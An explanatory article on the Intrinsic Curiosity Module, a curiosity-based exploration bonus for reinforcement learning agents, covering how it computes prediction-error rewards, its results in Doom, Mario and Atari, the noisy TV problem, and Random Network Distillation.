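# The Intrinsic Curiosity Module: exploration driven by prediction error

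## Prediction error as a reward, and how the module computes it

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is an add-on that rewards a reinforcement learning agent for reaching situations it failed to predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., ICML 2017) introduced it. The module learns a compact description of what the agent sees, predicts the next description, and uses the prediction error as a reward. This lets the agent keep learning where its task gives no feedback.

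Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $s_t$ of its environment (in a video game, the picture on the screen), chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, here a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment and defines the task, such as a game score, while intrinsic reward is computed by the agent itself.

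Exploration is difficult when extrinsic reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely, perhaps only when the agent reaches a goal. The standard exploration method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. Before the first reward, its ratings carry no information, so it is in effect acting at random. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with a chain of states. In each state, one action moves the agent a step along the chain and the other ends the attempt, and only the last state gives a reward. An agent acting at random needs about a million attempts ($2^{20}$) to make 20 correct choices in a row, and about a billion to make 30. More generally, with $A$ actions and a goal $H$ steps away, epsilon-greedy needs on the order of $A^H$ samples, according to *Guarantees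 for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022).

A designer can place small rewards along the route to the goal, and epsilon-greedy then does well. But in a variant of the task where these rewards lead into the wrong corner, the agent follows them there and again needs exponentially many attempts to find the goal. Placing the rewards well requires knowing where the goal is, and intrinsic reward is an attempt to provide frequent feedback without that knowledge.

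### Paying for novelty and paying for error

One option is to reward novelty. The agent counts its visits $N$ to each state and receives a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks with each visit. Such bonuses have mathematical guarantees in small environments, but they fail with images because the same frame hardly ever recurs exactly, so nearly every count is zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns each frame a probability $\rho$, and check the probability $\rho'$ that it would assign after seeing the same frame once more. A large rise means that the frame was unfamiliar. The pseudo-count is

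$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are four possible observations, and the model starts each with a count of one. Each observation starts with probability 1/4, and seeing it once would raise that to 2/5, which gives a pseudo-count of 1. In this model, the pseudo-count is always one more than the number of times the agent has seen the observation. The bonus is therefore 1 for an observation the agent has never seen and 1/2 for one it has seen three times.

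The other option, which ICM uses, is to reward prediction error. This needs a forward model, a network that predicts what comes next from the current observation and the action. Its error depends on the transition from one frame to the next, whereas a density model scores each frame by itself. Suppose an agent walks down a long corridor with a display showing how many steps it has taken. Every new number is a novel state and earns a novelty bonus, but a forward model that has learned to add one predicts it perfectly, so the agent gets no reward for prediction error. Conversely, a door that the agent has passed a thousand times is familiar, but what happens when the agent first pushes it can still be a surprise. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "novelty" for rarely visited states and "surprise" for errors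 in predicting the environment's dynamics.

Paying an agent for the errors of its own predictor is a much older idea than ICM. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, set out a system with two parts: a controller that acts and a world model that predicts the consequences. The controller receives reward whenever the world model's expectations and reality fail to match. The scheme limits itself, at least where the world is learnable. As the model improves on some part of the environment the error there shrinks, the reward dries up, and the controller moves on to parts that the model still gets wrong. Schmidhuber called this boredom. In modern notation, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, supply, the reward is

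$$r_t = \lVert \theta_t(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

where $\theta_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the world model's prediction at time $t$ and the bars denote ordinary distance. The original implementation was slightly less direct than this formula. An extra output of the model network learned to predict the model's own error, and the controller learned to choose actions that drove this output up.

*Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes the arrangement as a contest in which the controller maximises the same errors that the world model minimises, and dates it to a 1990 technical report. Because randomness keeps earning reward under this arrangement, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error.

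### Why not predict the pixels?

If the observation is an image, the obvious forward model predicts the next image, but its error can stay high for things that don't matter to the agent. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching tree leaves in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model and the position of every leaf is even harder to predict, so the agent stays interested in the leaves even though they don't affect what it can do or what can happen to it.

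This can badly distort the reward. Suppose a frame has 42 × 42 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and leaves fill 200 of the 1,764 pixels. If the model's prediction of each leaf pixel's brightness is off by 0.2, half the summed squared error is 200 × 0.04 / 2 = 4, and the agent receives that reward on every step for as long as the wind blows. Switching on a lamp for the first time might turn ten pixels from black to white, for a reward of 10 × 1 / 2 = 5, which is less than the agent gets from watching the leaves for two steps. The lamp's reward also disappears once the model has learned what the switch does.

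Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, found that on Atari games a model trained on raw frames gave almost equal bonuses at most time steps, which made the bonuses useless for guiding exploration. They moved the prediction into a feature space, where a network represents each observation as a list of numbers. Their features came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. This makes the prediction problem smaller, but an autoencoder still has to reproduce the whole picture, including any leaves in it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that the features of a variant, the variational autoencoder, may still contain irrelevant detail such as noise.

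So which changes should the features record? Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can alter an observation into three kinds:

1. things the agent controls;
2. things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver;
3. things it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as the leaves.

They argue that good features for curiosity should keep the first two kinds and ignore the third. ICM's central design choice is a training task meant to produce this filter automatically, so that nobody has to write one by hand for every environment.

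### One step of training

The features are learned by training a network, called an inverse model, to infer which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. If the agent turns left, the whole scene shifts to the right, so features that track the position of the walls help identify the action. Training doesn't push the features to record fluttering leaves, because they reveal nothing about the action. This training needs no human labels, since the agent's actions are already recorded, and this is what "self-supervised" means in the paper's title.

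A single step runs as follows. The agent, seeing $s_t$, draws an action $a_t$ from its policy and arrives at $s_{t+1}$. An encoder network turns both observations into feature vectors, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$. The inverse model $g$ looks at the two and guesses the action:

$$\hat{a}_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}; \theta_I).$$

Here $\theta_I$ stands for the adjustable weights of the encoder and the inverse model, and a hat marks an estimate. When the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, the inverse model outputs a probability for each one, and the inverse loss $L_I$ is small when it assigns a high probability to the action the agent took.

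Next the forward model $f$, with weights $\theta_F$, takes the current features and the true action and predicts the features of the next observation:

$$\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) = f(\phi(s_t), a_t; \theta_F).$$

It never sees $s_{t+1}$ before predicting. Its loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and the features that the encoder actually produced,

$$L_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert_2^2,$$

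and the intrinsic reward is the same quantity times a positive scaling factor $\eta$:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert_2^2.$$

The agent's total reward is $r_t = r^i_t + r^e_t$, where $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, which is zero most or all of the time. Many later papers, including *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), put an explicit weight on the intrinsic term. In ICM, $\eta$ serves as this weight by scaling the intrinsic reward relative to the extrinsic reward.

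Finally all the networks update. Pathak and colleagues write the whole problem as one objective:

$$\min_{\theta_P,\theta_I,\theta_F}\Big[-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(s_t;\theta_P)}\big[\textstyle\sum_t r_t\big] + (1-\beta)L_I + \beta L_F\Big].$$

The weights $\theta_P$ belong to the policy $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over what happens when the agent follows that policy. Because of the minus sign, minimising the first term maximises the average total reward. The constant $\lambda > 0$ sets how much that term counts relative to learning the reward signal, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight on that learning between the forward model and the inverse model.

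The definitions of the separate parts specify that the policy's weights are trained to maximise the reward and the forward model's weights to minimise its own loss, $L_F$. The formula has to be read with this division in mind, because the reward contains the forward model's error, and minimising over all the weights at once would seem to favour a forward model that predicts badly. The division produces Schmidhuber's contest, in which the policy learns to reach transitions where $L_F$ is large, and training the forward model on those transitions makes $L_F$ small.

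### The numbers, and a worked example

The encoder takes the current frame and the three before it as input, because a single frame cannot show motion. Each frame is greyscale and shrunk to 42 × 42 pixels. The frames pass through four convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. Each layer has 32 filters and roughly halves the width and height. The output is a 3 × 3 grid with 32 numbers per cell, so the encoder reduces 7,056 pixel values to 288 features.

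The inverse model joins the two feature vectors and passes them through a layer of 256 units to one output per action. The version for the shooting game Doom has four actions: forward, left, right and nothing. The forward model passes the 288 features and the action through a layer of 256 units and outputs 288 predicted features. Pathak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2, so the inverse loss weighs four times as much as the forward loss, and $\lambda$ to 0.1. They report no value for $\eta$, which makes the balance between curiosity and task harder to reproduce.

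The policy is a separate network with its own convolutional layers and a memory of 256 units. It learns by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which several copies of the agent, here twenty, play in parallel and update shared weights. A3C also trains an estimate of how much reward is still to come, and makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the estimate. The module does not depend on A3C, and Burda and colleagues later used the same kind of curiosity with a different learning algorithm, PPO.

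Suppose the encoder produces two features instead of 288, and let $\eta = 1$. The agent pushes a door, and the encoder turns the agent's next observation into (0.8, 0.1). The forward model had predicted (0.2, 0.3). The differences are 0.6 and −0.2, their squares add up to 0.40, and half of that is a reward of 0.20. If finding the goal earns a reward of 1, five prediction errors of this size earn the same total.

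The agent pushes the door several more times, and the forward model learns from each attempt. It now predicts (0.7, 0.1). Only the first feature is off, by 0.1, so the reward is 0.01 / 2 = 0.005, a fortieth of what it was. The agent would get little reward for pushing this door again.

The example keeps the true features fixed at (0.8, 0.1), but in real training they change because the encoder is learning too. The same view of the door may produce different numbers an hour later, so the error can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the door. Burda and colleagues consider this a drawback. They want features to be compact, sufficient (containing everything important) and stable, but features from an inverse model are only certain to be compact.

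### Do the features keep the right things?

They rate inverse dynamics features a "maybe" on sufficiency, and the three kinds of change help explain why. The inverse loss trains the encoder to keep whatever helps identify the agent's action. That includes things the agent controls, but not the leaves. It usually doesn't include the other driver's vehicle either. The vehicle may be about to run the agent over, but one can usually tell whether the agent stepped left without looking at it. The loss trains the encoder to keep the vehicle only if it changes what the agent's own actions do, for example by blocking the way. Pathak and colleagues' argument that the features ignore irrelevant change is therefore better supported than the hope that they retain everything relevant.

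A second gap is that the features can miss even things the agent does control. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives a counterexample with six states in a ring, where one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back. Suppose the encoder gives states on opposite sides of the ring the same features: 1 and 4 both become X, 2 and 5 become Y, and 3 and 6 become Z. Moves from X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X are always forward, and the reverse moves are always backward. The inverse model can therefore identify every action without error, even though the features don't distinguish one side of the ring from the other.

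An agent that has only moved among states 6, 1, 2 and 3 has already seen every transition between X, Y and Z in both directions. Its forward model can predict all of them, so the first visits to states 4 and 5 produce no curiosity reward. The example proves that an encoder can confuse different states even with a perfect inverse loss, but it does not show that the encoder confuses rooms in Doom.

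One fix is to infer actions from observations several steps apart. There are proofs that such multi-step models recover what the agent controls, but they assume strict conditions. The conditions for one leading method, listed in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), include a finite number of states, deterministic changes in what the agent controls, and background noise that does not depend on the agent's actions.

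### What ICM added

Most of the parts were available before 2017. The reward for prediction error is Schmidhuber's, and Bhaskara and Wang accordingly class ICM as a version of his first 1991 proposal with the error measured in learned features. Measuring the error in learned features was not new either, since Stadie and colleagues had done it with their autoencoder. (Their bonus also shrank on a fixed schedule as training went on. ICM has no such schedule, so its reward fades only if the forward model gets better.)

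The pairing of forward and inverse models came from a robotics project that shared an author with ICM. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a robot poke objects on a table more than 100,000 times and trained both models together on the before and after images. They also explained why the feature space should not be trained with the forward model alone. If features only have to be predictable, the easiest solution is to turn every image into zeros. Requiring that the action can also be inferred from the features prevents this, and ICM uses the same method.

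In the poking project, though, the forward model regularised the features, and the robot used the learned models to choose pokes that would move an object to a target. Its training pokes were random. Pathak and colleagues introduced a new element in ICM by rewarding the policy with the forward model's error, measured in features shaped by the inverse model. This reward influences where the agent goes next, and so which transitions both models learn from.

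## What agents learned from curiosity in Doom, Mario and 54 environments

Pathak and colleagues made three claims for their module: curiosity helps an agent find a sparse reward, it makes an agent explore well with no extrinsic reward, and the skills an agent learns this way carry over to new places. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agent could explore a map well and still be slow to learn from a reward it finds there, or it could explore one map well just by memorising it.

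### Searching for a vest in Doom

The main test with a sparse reward used VizDoom, a research version of Doom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, with a vest at a fixed spot. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the vest and nothing for anything else. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the vest or after 2,100 steps.

Pathak and colleagues varied the difficulty by moving the starting point. In the "dense" setting, the agent starts at one of 17 places chosen at random, some of them close to the vest. In the "sparse" setting it always starts 270 steps away by the best route, and in the "very sparse" setting 350 steps away. The reward is the same in all three settings, so "dense" means only that the agent finds it by chance more often.

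"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" compared three agents in Doom: plain A3C, which explored by epsilon-greedy, A3C with ICM, and A3C with a simpler module that predicted pixels and had no inverse model. With dense rewards, ICM learned much faster than plain A3C. With sparse rewards, plain A3C failed, while both curious agents solved the task at about the same speed. With very sparse rewards, plain A3C and the pixel version never succeeded, while ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three runs per method.

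The pixel version's success in the sparse setting suggests that a reward for prediction error was enough there, even without learned features. Pathak and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed start sees the same wall textures at the beginning of every attempt, which makes pixels easier to predict than when it starts in 17 different places. Learned features did matter with varied starting points, on the longest route, and in a separate test with white noise covering part of the screen.

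To check whether any fluctuating extra reward would have gotten the agent unstuck, Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the vest.

The comparison with a rival method is weaker. VIME rewards an agent for gaining information about how its environment works. In the sparse setting, the average scores after training were:

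| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0% | 0% |
| TRPO | 26.0% | 0% |
| VIME with TRPO | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| ICM with A3C | 100% | 100% |

TRPO is a different learning algorithm from A3C, and Pathak and colleagues took both TRPO rows from a concurrent paper by Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, which used its own setup, so they left these results out of their plots. The gap between 100% and 46.1% reflects differences in the learner and setup as well as the bonus. The comparison with plain A3C isolates the effect of the bonus much better, though it still rests on three runs on one map.

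### Exploring with no reward at all

Pathak and colleagues then removed the vest's reward and trained the Doom agent on curiosity alone. It learned to walk along corridors and through many rooms, and it crossed the whole map many times, although the farthest rooms were more than 250 steps away. Agents acting at random often got stuck against a wall. The evidence is a video and a few example maps with the visited rooms coloured in. Pathak and colleagues give no average number of rooms visited, so the size of the advantage over random agents is hard to judge.

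Super Mario Bros. gave a clearer measure, since the distance Mario travels is easy to record. The agent chose among 14 actions and received no reward from the game for points, progress or survival. It still learned to get through more than 30% of Level 1, and to dodge and kill enemies on the way. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the level, so staying alive leads to more curiosity reward.

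The Mario agent could not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that gets the sequence wrong dies and receives no further reward, so it has no sign that anything lies beyond the pit. Prediction error can reward the agent for landing on the other side, but only after it has landed there. Pathak and colleagues regarded this as mostly a problem of policy learning, separate from curiosity, and a much larger experiment the following year supports their view.

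### Scaling up to 54 environments

Burda and colleagues, a team that included three of ICM's four inventors, trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Mario, a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a 3D maze. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents, and hid the end-of-episode signal from them because it can leak information about the score.

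The study's main comparison was between feature spaces. Each agent earned reward for prediction error, as in ICM, measured in pixels, in the features of a variational autoencoder (VAE), in inverse dynamics features or in random features. Random features come from a network that keeps its initial random weights for the whole of training. Burda and colleagues judged the four by the criteria they had set for good features:

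| Feature space | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| VAE features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |

No option has all three properties, so the choice had to come from experiment. On Mario and eight Atari games, pixels did badly everywhere, and VAE features did no better than the two remaining options and were somewhat unstable. Burda and colleagues then ran inverse dynamics features and random features on all 48 Atari games. Agents with inverse dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the games, and agents with random features in 70%. (The paper's appendix gives 71% and 67% for the greater part of training.)

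Random play is a low bar, but these agents were trained without the score. In most of the games, they earned points by seeking out transitions they could not predict. Burda and colleagues attribute this to game designers, who lay out games so that a player who keeps finding new things also makes progress. In some games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

ICM's own features beat random features in only 55% of the Atari games, or about 26 of 48, so an untrained network was nearly as good a basis for curiosity as one trained to identify the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues think random features work well because they stay fixed, which gives the forward model a steady target, and because a random network preserves enough information about Atari's simple images. Atari games may also contain little of the irrelevant movement that inverse dynamics features are meant to filter out,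 which would limit the advantage of those features.

Agents later got much further in Mario than they had in 2017. Using a different learning algorithm (PPO) and training 100 times as long, the agent passed several levels. Burda and colleagues then raised the number of copies of the game running in parallel from 128 to 2,048, so that each update used far more experience. That agent, still trained on curiosity alone, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

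People rightly cite this result as a success for curiosity, but the caption to the scaling plot identifies the method as random features, so the result does not come from ICM's inverse model. The same bonus also did much better with 2,048 copies of the environment than with 128, which suggests that the learning algorithm and the amount of data account for a good part of the success. The plot shows progress by number of updates rather than frames of play, and Burda and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how efficiently the agent uses its experience.

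### Do the skills transfer?

Both papers tested whether a curious agent had learned something general. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues trained a Mario agent on Level 1 with curiosity as its only reward, then measured how far it got on Levels 2 and 3. They tested it both unchanged and after further curiosity training on the new level ("fine-tuning"), and compared it with agents that started from scratch. The figures are mean distances with standard errors. The agent averaged 711 on Level 1.

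| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 31.9 ± 4.2 | 319.3 ± 9.7 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 ± 37.9 | 97.5 ± 17.4 |
| From scratch, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 ± 22.5 | 11.8 ± 3.3 |
| From scratch, longer (3.5 million on Level 2, 5 million on Level 3) | 455.5 ± 33.4 | 42.2 ± 6.4 |

On Level 2 the unchanged agent hardly moved. Pathak and colleagues blame the level's darker look, and fine-tuning did fix the problem. They also say the fine-tuned agent beat even the agent that trained from scratch for longer, but the two covered about the same distance on average (466 and 455.5, a difference smaller than either standard error). There is modest evidence that the fine-tuned agent had a head start, since it got past a distance of 600 more often (42.6% of the time against 28.1%) with slightly less total training (3 million iterations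 against 3.5 million).

Level 3 provides the best evidence for transfer and the oddest result in the paper. Without further training, the agent travelled more than seven times as far as one that had trained on Level 3 for 5 million iterations. Fine-tuning then cut its distance from 319.3 to 97.5. According to Pathak and colleagues, the agent reached a point it could not get past and had already learned to predict everything before it. The curiosity reward therefore fell to almost nothing, and the policy gradually got worse. They compare this to boredom, but unlike Schmidhuber's bored controller, this agent could not reach another part of the world.

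In Doom, an agent trained on curiosity alone in one map was then moved to the task of finding a vest, which had a very sparse reward and used a different map and textures. With that reward switched on, the agent learned faster and scored higher than an ICM agent starting from scratch. The version that predicts pixels failed completely. Transfer of this kind is more practical because the agent uses what it learned to perform a task.

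Burda and colleagues repeated the Mario test with two feature spaces. Agents with inverse dynamics features transferred what they had learned on Level 1-1 to Levels 1-2 and 1-3, though less strongly to 1-3. Agents with random features transferred it only to 1-2. This result is the study's main argument for training the features, though Burda and colleagues say it needs checking in many more environments.

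The two sets of Mario results are hard to pool because the papers contradict each other about the levels. Pathak and colleagues describe Level 2 as a night scene and Level 3 as a day scene like Level 1, whereas Burda and colleagues describe Level 1-2 as the day scene and Level 1-3 as the night scene. Both papers use the change of scenery to explain why transfer worked or failed, so at least one explanation may refer to the wrong level.

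### Does the bonus help outside Doom?

Burda and colleagues also tested curiosity combined with a task reward. They built a 3D maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room farthest from the goal and rewarded it only for reaching the goal. PPO without curiosity did not find the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, using either inverse dynamics or random features, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. This is good support for the Doom result, since both the maze and the learning algorithm were different. Results were worse in a version of the maze with a television in it.

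Their small Atari test was less convincing. They added the curiosity reward, scaled to a hundredth of its strength, to the score in five games where points are rare, and report an improvement in four. In Venture, one of the four, the mean rose from 0 to 416, with a standard error of 416. Over three runs, those figures result when one run scores and the other two get nothing. In Private Eye the mean fell from about 5,020 to 3,037. In the appendix, they concede that the differences are not large and suggest that the mix of rewards needed tuning.

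Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested this more systematically in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. Earlier papers had paired each new bonus with a different learning algorithm and a different amount of training, so nobody could tell what had produced the gains. Taïga and colleagues used the same learner, a strong Atari agent called Rainbow, with every bonus, and compared ICM, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count with plain epsilon-greedy. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards, and ran them on 60 games.

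On Montezuma's Revenge, ICM averaged 2,796 points after 200 million frames, against 780 for epsilon-greedy. The older pseudo-count methods reached 4,652 and 5,028. On the six other games with sparse rewards, epsilon-greedy did about as well as any of the bonuses, and on Gravitar it clearly beat them all, with 1,999 points against 1,333 for ICM.

ICM's raw score was higher than epsilon-greedy's in 22 of the 60 games, lower in 36 and equal in two. Many of the gaps are too small to be meaningful, such as 19.9 against 20.3 in Pong, but some are large. In the racing game Enduro, the ICM agent scored 1,683 after 50 million frames and 32 after 200 million, while epsilon-greedy stayed above 2,100.

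The bonus that made A3C succeed in Doom did little for Rainbow. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides part of the bonus's benefit. It stores past transitions and replays the important ones more often, so it can learn from a rare event without a bonus that leads it to repeat the event. The games were also labelled "hard exploration" when agents were weaker. Older learners using epsilon-greedy failed at several of them, but newer learners using it succeed.

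The study by Taïga and colleagues is a serious objection to the general claim that curiosity helps with sparse rewards. It doesn't apply to the reward-free results, since every agent in the study received the game score, and it doesn't overturn the maze results, where the agent without a bonus found nothing. The study also retuned only RND and one of the pseudo-counts on other games, so ICM might have done somewhat better with different settings.

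Implementation settings matter a great deal. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) reimplemented eight intrinsic rewards with particular care over details such as the scaling of inputs and rewards. They tested ICM on DoorKey, a task in the simple grid world MiniGrid in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Their ICM succeeded 60% of the time on the large version of the task and 83% on the small one, compared with 0% and 20% in earlier work. They found that almost every method failed to explore unless they normalised the intrinsic reward, which means keeping its scale steady during training. A poor guess at ICM's unreported $\eta$ could therefore alone make a reimplementation fail.

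When implemented well, ICM compares favourably with similar methods on small puzzles. *ARM-FM* (2025) found that ICM was consistently better on DoorKey than RND and a bonus based on disagreement between several forward models, using Yuan and colleagues' code for the comparison. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) found that ICM came a close second to simple visit counts in MiniGrid when the agent received a compact code for each grid square. When the agent received colour images instead, ICM performed poorly on everything except an empty room, even though it was designed for images. This may be because most of these MiniGrid tasks generate a new layout for every attempt, whereas the Doom agent saw the same map throughout.

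*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that adding an ICM or RND bonus can hinder learning where rewards are frequent. This fits the Atari results, since most of the 60 games give points often.

ICM may also stop helping when the reward is too far away. In the best-replicated recent test, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026, *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*) ran PPO with and without ICM in MiniGrid mazes of two, three, four and six rooms, with 50 runs for each. The only reward was at the end of the last room. In the two-room maze, where PPO needed no help, PPO with ICM finished slightly below PPO alone. ICM was clearly useful with three and four rooms, but gave almost no advantage with six, where an agent needs curiosity most.

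Blad and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent turning on the spot. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so turning reveals squares that were not in its last observation, and the forward model can never learn to predict them. The inverse model doesn't filter them out either, because it uses the shift in the visible layout to identify the action as a turn. The agent therefore keeps earning curiosity reward for looking around, and the larger the maze, the more of its time it spends turning instead of crossing rooms.

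## The noisy TV problem: random events and learnable ones

An agent that keeps turning on the spot has found a steady source of prediction error. The extreme case is a television showing white noise. No frame helps to predict the next, so a curious agent can watch the screen forever. OpenAI compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem, and Pathak and colleagues credit the example to a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber.

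### Error that learning removes and error that stays

Suppose the television adds one feature to the agent's view, which is +1 or −1 at random on every step. The forward model does best by predicting 0. It is then always off by 1, so the ICM reward is $0.5\eta$ on every step, however long the agent watches. Suppose a new room gives a reward of $2\eta$ on the first visit, and the reward halves with each later visit as the forward model learns. By the fourth visit, the reward is $0.25\eta$, less than the television gives on each step. The rewards from all visits to the room total at most $4\eta$, which the television gives in eight steps.

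With squared error, the average reward for a transition splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^i_t] = \frac{\eta}{2}\lVert \mu - \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}V.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the features that can follow the current observation and action, and $V$ is their total variance around that average. The first part is reducible (or epistemic) error, which shrinks as experience moves the prediction towards $\mu$. The second part is irreducible (or aleatoric) error, which more experience does not remove. ICM rewards the agent for both parts, although only the reducible part indicates that the agent has something left to learn.

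An agent with a perfect model would therefore seek out the most random transitions it could find. Burda and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm, too small a model or missing information can have the same effect even when the environment isn't random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore every other object.

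### Why ICM was supposed to be immune

Pathak and colleagues argued in 2017 that ICM's features avoid the noisy TV problem. Their argument assumes that noise does not reveal the agent's action and that the encoder leaves out whatever it doesn't need to identify that action. If both assumptions hold, noise never enters the features and the agent gets no reward for encountering it.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested ICM's robustness to noise on the sparse-reward task in Doom by replacing 40% of the agent's view with a fixed region of white noise. ICM still reached a perfect score, while the version that predicts pixels did much worse than without the noise.

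This is good evidence that ICM can pick out a useful signal under constant noise. But the noise filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so the agent had nothing to gain by staying in one place. A television in one room is a different problem because the agent can choose to watch it.

The premise that the encoder leaves out what it doesn't need is also doubtful. The inverse loss doesn't reward the encoder for recording noise, but it doesn't penalise it either. The encoder starts with random weights, which preserve some information about everything in the input, and noise can remain if it doesn't interfere with identifying the action. As written, ICM's joint objective does add a mild penalty, because the forward loss also depends on the encoder's output, but this penalty applies to anything hard to predict, including things worth exploring.

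### A television with a remote control

The assumption that noise doesn't reveal the agent's action fails when the agent controls the noise. Suppose the agent has a button that switches the television to a random channel. The inverse model can then tell that the agent pressed the button by comparing the pictures before and after. This requires the encoder to give different channels different features, so the training that was meant to filter out the noise adds it to the feature space. The forward model can't predict which channel comes next, so each press produces a prediction error and therefore a reward.

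Burda and colleagues built such a television in 2018 because they had not noticed the problem in their game experiments. They put it in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changes the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse dynamics features and random features. In some runs, the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. However, it also earned a reward for reaching the goal, which gave it a reason to leave the TV. An agent trained on curiosity alone would not have that reason.

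Pathak, the ICM paper's lead author, later accepted the objection. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta write that inverse-model features can handle noisy observations but fail when the agent itself causes the noise.

Ordinary games can contain the same trap. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Bank Heist, an Atari game about robbing banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves or enters the maze. An agent trained only on curiosity, with inverse dynamics features, explored at first, but then kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

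### Random Network Distillation

One response is to keep prediction error as the reward but change what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- the predictor has trained on too few similar examples;
- the thing it has to predict is random;
- it lacks necessary information, or is too simple for the task;
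- training fails to find the best predictor available.

Only a lack of similar examples is a good reason to explore. Their method, RND, is designed to remove errors from randomness and from missing information or an overly simple predictor. A target network with fixed random weights $f$ turns the observation that the agent has just reached into a list of numbers. A second network, $\hat{f}$, sees the same observation and learns to produce the same numbers. Its error is the reward:

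$$r^i_t = \lVert \hat{f}(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

In RND, the same observation always has the same target output, and a predictor with the target's architecture can in principle match it exactly. The prediction error is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as the predictor trains on similar ones. RND is therefore closer to a visit count than to ICM. It rewards novelty and ignores the effects of the agent's actions.

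In 2018 RND set a record on Montezuma's Revenge, averaging 8,152 points. An average human player scores 4,753, and the best earlier method that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state scored 3,700. The same learning algorithm without a bonus scored 2,497. OpenAI reports that a larger run, with 1,024 copies of the game, averaged about 10,000 points and reached 20 to 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

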